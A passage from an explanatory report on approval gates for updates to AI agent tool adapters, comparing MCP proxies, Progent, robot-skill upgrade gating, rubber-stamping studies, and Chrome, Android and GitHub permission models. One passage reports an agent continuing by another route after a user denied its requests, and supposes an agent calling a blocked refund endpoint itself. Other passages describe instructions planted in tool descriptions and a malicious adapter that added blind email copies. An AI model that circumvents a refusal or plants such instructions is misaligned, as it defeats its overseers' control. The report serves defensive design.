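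The evidence comes from an audit of three days' records in July 2026. Five code changes reached the stage where an approval is tied to one exact version. Three went on to the test environment and two stopped. In one case a new commit arrived after the approval, and the system discarded both the approval and the old test results. Pang and colleagues, who all work for the company, call this a single observed episode. They also acknowledge that the code can still change between the check and the release. The strictness also caused a delay when one approver replied with the right phrase plus some extra text. The reply didn't count, and the agent waited two more hours for an exact one.

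MCPProxy, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers, provides a ready-made approval gate. According to MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine*, it hashes each tool's name, description and input schema. If a tool is new or its hash has changed, the program hides it from the agent and refuses calls to it until the operator approves it. Unchanged tools on the same server keep working. The program also stores the old definition so the operator can see both versions.

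Two details weaken MCPProxy's approval requirement. When MCPProxy first connects to a server that the operator trusts, it approves every tool automatically, so later versions may be compared against a baseline that no one reviewed. The banner about tools awaiting approval also has an "Approve All" button and a hint about the setting that turns the review off. The documentation describes no tests of the program's effect.

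Under all three of these designs, even a corrected spelling mistake in a tool description needs a new approval.

### Letting narrower versions through

A gate can interrupt people less often if it lets permissions narrow without approval. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) does this for the policy that limits an agent during a task. A language model writes a list of allowed tool calls from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Before each revision takes effect, a solver checks whether it allows any call that the current policy forbids. Expansions need approval, while narrowings apply at once. For example, if the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the policy can shrink to messages addressed to `alice` without approval.

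The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the data. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. This fell to 1.0% when Progent accepted every expansion automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed each one. Most of the protection therefore came from the narrow starting policy rather than the approvals.

Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, but the share is probably higher for adapter updates. During a task, an agent mostly learns details that narrow its policy, whereas developers mostly publish new versions to add things. On the real releases that Ameur and colleagues collected, their rule without labels would require approval for 645 of 1,197 changed schemas, or 54%.

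*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested the fullest version of a gate, but on simulated robot arms. Each new version of a skill such as grasping or placing passes through registration, compatibility checks, a sandbox, a shadow run, activation, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback. Of the 42 candidate upgrades tested, 24 were deliberately faulty. The initial checks blocked 18 of the faulty ones, including all six that required more permissions, and accepted all 18 sound ones. But the manifests for those six listed the extra permissions, and an adapter that gains power without declaring it would be a harder test.

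Over six rounds of upgrades, a system that installed every upgrade ended with an unsafe activation rate of 60%, compared with zero for the system with the full gate. Its robots completed 72.9% of their tasks, compared with 67.4% under the gate, a difference that could be due to chance. Rollback, the last safeguard, worked in 79.8% of the cases where an activated upgrade later misbehaved.

The shadow run is the stage most worth borrowing. The new version receives the same live inputs as the old one but controls nothing, and Qin and colleagues report that this revealed faults that sandbox testing had missed. An invoicing adapter would need a modified design, because two versions acting on each call would create every invoice twice. The new version could pass its web request to a recorder that never sends it, and the operator could then compare it with the old version's request. This would expose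 an added blind copy like the one in `postmark-mcp`, provided someone had run the adapter on an ordinary email. An adapter that needs the reply to one request to build the next would have to use recorded replies.

### How many questions each rule produces

Ameur and colleagues used the 21 months of releases from their pilot study to count how often a client would have to ask for approval under different rules.

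| When the client asks | Questions about existing tools | Including 907 new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| The new schema accepts a call that the old one rejected | 693 | 1,600 |
| Ameur and colleagues' rule without labels | 645 | 1,552 |
| An old call would fail (compatibility) | 617 | 1,524 |

Pinning the whole definition produces 807 approval requests in which only the title or description changed. These requests waste the time of a user who trusts the provider, but the rules that require fewer approvals would let through instructions planted in a description.

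The label-free rule and the compatibility rule require approval almost equally often, but for different changes. At least 323 of the compatibility rule's 617 approval requests are for changes that broke old calls without giving the agent anything new. The same rule lets through all 412 compatible changes that widened a schema. The label-free rule's extra protection requires only 28 more approval requests on this collection, which is the best argument for checking authority directly.

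Simple inclusion, in the third row, produces 48 more questions than the label-free rule and still lets through 22 changes that the label-free rule would stop. Seven of those changes widen what the agent can do, and the other 15 could not be decided under that rule.

New tools account for 58% of the label-free total, so a better schema comparison can't reduce that total much. The client could reduce it further by hiding each new tool until someone wants it, which interrupts nobody and breaks no existing work. The 907 questions would then become entries in a list that the user may never open.

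Grouping the questions would also help. The collection has 565 pairs of successive releases, so the label-free total averages fewer than three questions per update, and a client could show them on one screen. One server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, a change that a person needs to decide on only once.

Nobody would use all 39 servers, so these totals don't describe one person's workload. They also understate how often very active packages change, because the researchers sampled at most 20 releases of each package. Even so, Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions "still invite rubber-stamping", and have not measured how many a user would consider unnecessary.

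### Whether people read the questions

The best data on rubber-stamping comes from coding agents, which ask for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* had earlier reported Anthropic's figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

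Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

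The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the figures to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default. But these limitations are unlikely to fully explain an error this large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem in the field. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Similarly, a prompt to approve "version 1.0.16" of an email adapter doesn't show what that version can do.

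Many users turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, points out that such "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts. If an adapter ties such a choice to a tool's name, the choice also covers every later version of the tool.

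These findings are strong evidence against an approval gate whose questions are mixed in with requests to run commands. But the same users who accept 97% of those requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Although some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern, they at least show that people will read and refuse a longer proposal that comes less often. A single screen per release, with four plain statements about refunds and emails, is more like a plan than like one of dozens of shell commands in an afternoon.

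Nobody appears to have tested that screen. The design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) would suit such a test. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's actions using one of four interfaces. Two presented the same facts, one ordered by time and the other organized around accumulated consequences. A similar experiment could show one group the nine manifest lines and another the four statements, and include some updates that should be refused.

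Software could also make the decision. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would share data with an agent. Its high-confidence predictions are 94.4% accurate. But accuracy is measured against what people chose, so a model trained on users who approve nearly everything would learn to do the same. A fixed policy such as "no new destinations for data" is cruder but doesn't depend on users' past choices.

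An agent may work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee described denying several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. If the approver refuses the refund tool, an agent with command-line access might try to call the refund endpoint itself. It can do so only if it can read the credential, which is a good reason to store the credential where neither the model nor its command line can reach it.

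### Chrome, Google Play and GitHub Apps

Browsers and phones faced these trade-offs years before agents did. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Some permissions don't trigger one. For instance, an extension that can already read all websites can add access to the user's tabs without a further warning. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* states that the aim is to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate.

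Chrome requires new approval when an update widens what an extension can do, not whenever anything changes. In *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, Flo (2023) worried about losing users when an extension moved to a new format. Oliver Dunk answered that Chrome disables an extension only if the change has a non-trivial effect on what it can do, and that in practice the developer should look for warnings the user hasn't seen before.

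Developers can lose many users when an update asks for a new permission. In *Losing 50000 Chrome extension users*, Maddock describes adding a permission so that his extension could open two pop-up windows. He considered the use harmless, but the warning covered far more than he needed. He made the permission optional, so that the extension would request it only when a user needed the feature, but he kept losing users during the 12 hours Google took to review the correction.

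Users who never responded to the prompt lost the whole extension, including the parts they had used for years. A gate that disables all of version 1 while someone considers version 2 would repeat this mistake. It would also encourage developers to request broad permissions at the start, when users will see a prompt anyway.

Google Play, by contrast, sorted Android permissions into groups in 2014. SecurityWeek reported that a user who had accepted one permission in a group would not have to approve others in the same group when the app updated. SC Magazine's *Google Play Store update means Android app permissions can be changed* describes a Reddit user who tested this by publishing an app and then an update with additional permissions, including ones for sending text messages and formatting the file system. Google Play accepted the update without asking for approval of the new permissions.

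*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (2020) later measured how often this happened across 2,865,553 app releases. In a representative app store, more than 17% of apps had at some point requested a new permission classed as dangerous that Android granted without asking the user. The apps used over 56% of those permissions, and some apps leaked users' locations, contacts and call histories.

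The figure covers each app's whole lifetime, so the rate per update is much lower. It is still the best available evidence of what happens when a platform reduces approval prompts by bundling permissions. A broad OAuth scope such as `invoices.write` bundles permissions in the same way.

GitHub handles permission changes better for GitHub Apps. When a developer adds a permission, GitHub asks each account that installed the app to approve it, and the permission has no effect there until someone does. An account that doesn't approve keeps the app with its existing permissions, though GitHub warns that the app may not work as expected. Permission removals take effect immediately.

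People keep the app even if they ignore the email. The developer, who usually runs the app on their own servers, can start using the new code straight away. GitHub limits what the code can do to each account but doesn't approve the code itself.

### Running new code under old limits

That suggests an answer to people who find approval gates too slow. An operator could release every new adapter version at once but enforce the old version's endpoint list, arguments and scopes around it until someone approves more. For version 2 of the invoicing adapter, it would work like this:

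| Change in version 2 | Old limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New refund tool | The client hides it, and a network filter allows only the three old endpoints | No refunds |
| New `callback_url` argument | The client checks calls against the old schema | The agent can't choose an address |
| `send_now` defaults to true | The client writes `false` whenever the agent leaves it out | New invoices stay drafts |
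| Token with `invoices.write` | The operator keeps the old token | The service refuses refunds |
| `get_invoice` sends an email | None | The customer gets the email |

Something outside the adapter has to enforce the limits, because the new code could skip any check inside it. The client can enforce the schema. For the endpoint list, the operator needs a separate program that holds the token, inspects each outgoing web request and adds the token only if the request matches the list. If the adapter holds the token and has unrestricted internet access, it can bypass that program.

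Even then, checking only the endpoint and the tool call is not enough. To catch the blind copies in `postmark-mcp`, a filter would have had to compare the body of each request with what the old version sent, and it would still have missed them if users had been sending blind copies legitimately.

Changes of meaning also get through. Suppose `amount` is in euros in version 1 and in cents in version 2. A call with an amount of 900 still passes every old limit, but it bills the customer nine euros instead of 900. If the change went the other way, the bill would be a hundred times too high. As with the emails, the operator would need a test or a notice from the provider to find the change.

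The method also doesn't protect the computer the adapter runs on. New code can read local files or start other programs without calling any endpoint, so a local adapter also needs a sandbox whose own limits stay the same as they were for the old version.

Ameur and colleagues have built part of such a system. Their prototype stands between the client and a local server and checks every call against the approved schema, which adds about half a millisecond. When a tool's schema widens, the prototype hides the whole tool until the user decides, so adding `callback_url` would stop the agent from creating any invoices in the meantime. Allowing calls that fit the old schema would disrupt the user less, but the new code might handle those calls differently. The prototype also doesn't inspect the adapter's web requests.

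No study seems to have compared the two approaches on real adapter updates. GitHub Apps show that keeping old limits on new code can work on a large platform, but GitHub controls both the permissions and the service behind them, while an adapter's operator usually controls neither.

### Security fixes and retired APIs

Delay is a serious objection to any gate that holds whole versions. For example, FastMCP's fix for path arguments that contain `..` only narrows what an agent can do, but a gate that requires approval for every version would leave the flaw open until somebody approved the fix. A gate that exempts narrowing versions would release it immediately.

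Developers often combine a fix with new features, and the diff then widens permissions. Keeping the old limits is most useful in this case, because the fix can start working while the new tools wait for approval. This doesn't work if the fix itself needs more access. For example, if the provider replaces a permanent key with short-lived tokens, the new adapter has to call an endpoint that issues them. An operator could approve that endpoint quickly and leave the rest of the diff for later.

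Updating quickly can also be dangerous. Snyk publicly warned about `postmark-mcp` nine days after the harmful version came out, so users who had waited two weeks before updating would have avoided it. A sensible gate might therefore run announced security fixes immediately and delay other releases, although an attacker can call any release a security fix.

Reviewers have less flexibility when an API is retired. If the invoicing provider replaces `/v1/invoices` with `/v2/invoices`, the old adapter stops working and the old endpoint list blocks the new adapter, so someone has to decide before the shutdown. That decision can be limited to whether the three approved operations may continue at their new addresses with the same arguments and scopes. Refunds and callback addresses can be decided separately later.

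This works only if the provider gives notice, and Serbout and Pautasso found that developers often remove API paths without any. The operator finds out when calls begin to fail, and has to choose between an agent that can't do its work and a new version that nobody has reviewed. A few hours of failure may be tolerable for an adapter that only reads invoices, but a company that pays its suppliers through an agent should set up another way to pay them before calls fail.
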